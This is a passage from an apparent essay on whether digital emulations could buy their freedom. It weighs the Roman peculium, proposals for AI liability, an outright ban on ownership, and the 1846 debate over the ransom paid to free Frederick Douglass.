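Lawyers have also looked to the Roman peculium as a model for machines. In SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008), Andrew Katz applied it to software that makes deals for its owner. Roman law had to protect owners from a slave's bad bargains while giving customers enough security to trade with him.

*Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence* (Heine and Quintavalla, 2023) describes how Roman law came to hold owners liable for their slaves' contracts. At first owners did not have to honour these contracts, so people were reluctant to deal with slaves. Magistrates gradually introduced six kinds of claim against owners. An owner who put a slave in charge of a ship or a shop was liable for all the debts of that business. An owner who had only given the slave a peculium was liable up to the amount in it. Heine and Quintavalla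 think AI law could similarly set different limits on liability for different kinds of work.

Pagallo's *Vital, Sophia, and Co* (2018) lists a modern peculium, registers and insurance among the ways to make robots accountable in business. He says the purpose is efficient transactions, not the dignity of robots, and he rejects full legal personhood for them in the foreseeable future. He had earlier warned lawyers to use the comparison with Roman slaves cautiously. Izumo considers a peculium for a driverless taxi.

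These proposals would give a robot a fund so that customers could claim against it, which could get in the way of self-purchase. An emulation who had saved 450 of the 500 she needed might lose all of it because of one bad contract. In Rome, the owner could usually deduct what the slave owed him before other creditors received anything. A worker saving for her freedom would need insurance or a separate fund for business debts, and an account that neither her customers nor her owner's creditors could claim.

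### Why not forbid ownership?

A state that could inspect every host and register every copy could use the same officials to enforce a ban on owning emulations. A ban would be simpler than self-purchase, because nobody would have to value a worker or decide how to divide her credit between copies. Self-purchase might also never reduce the number of slaves.

But governments do not always use the power they have. Slavery lasted in Cuba for 44 years after the colonial government made coartación a right, and Brazil's planters fought even the law of 1871, which let them keep most of their slaves. Legislators who would reject a ban might still vote for a right of self-purchase, which would let some workers buy their freedom. But that right might also delay a ban, as Varella and Barcia think coartación did.

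A ban on ownership would require many of the same institutions. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden copies, and free emulations would still need banks, courts and a register. The state would not need valuers or payments to owners. The objection is therefore right about any state willing and able to enforce a ban. Self-purchase makes sense only as a second choice, for places where lawmakers refuse to end ownership.

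### Does payment admit the owner's right?

Paying an owner for freedom may seem to concede that he had a right to sell it. Abolitionists argued about this in 1846, while Frederick Douglass was lecturing in Britain. Douglass had escaped from slavery in Maryland eight years earlier, but under American law his owner, Hugh Auld, could still seize him if he went home to his family. Anna and Ellen Richardson of Newcastle organised a collection, and Douglass's supporters paid Auld £150 to free him. Henry C. Wright, an American abolitionist, urged Douglass to reject the bargain because it treated him as property that Auld could sell.

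Douglass replied that the money was meant to get him out of Auld's power, not to compensate a slaveholder. He argued that buying a man out of slavery was different from buying him into it. He also planned to show people the papers as evidence against the American government. In his 1855 autobiography he called the payment a ransom, like money extorted by a robber.

This is a good defence of the people who paid, but it works less well for a legislature that makes payment a condition of freedom. A robber sets his own ransom, but the Brazilian state set up a procedure for deciding what a slave owed her owner, and so treated his claim as valid. Paying a ransom is also riskier if the kidnapper can easily produce another captive, as the accountant's owner could and Auld could not.

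Requiring an emulation to repay the cost of making her would concede less to the idea that she can be owned than putting a price on her would. Salib's plan comes closer to such a debt because it bases its cap on what the investors spent. But if they could collect a hundred times that amount, the worker might find it hard to tell the debt from a price on herself.
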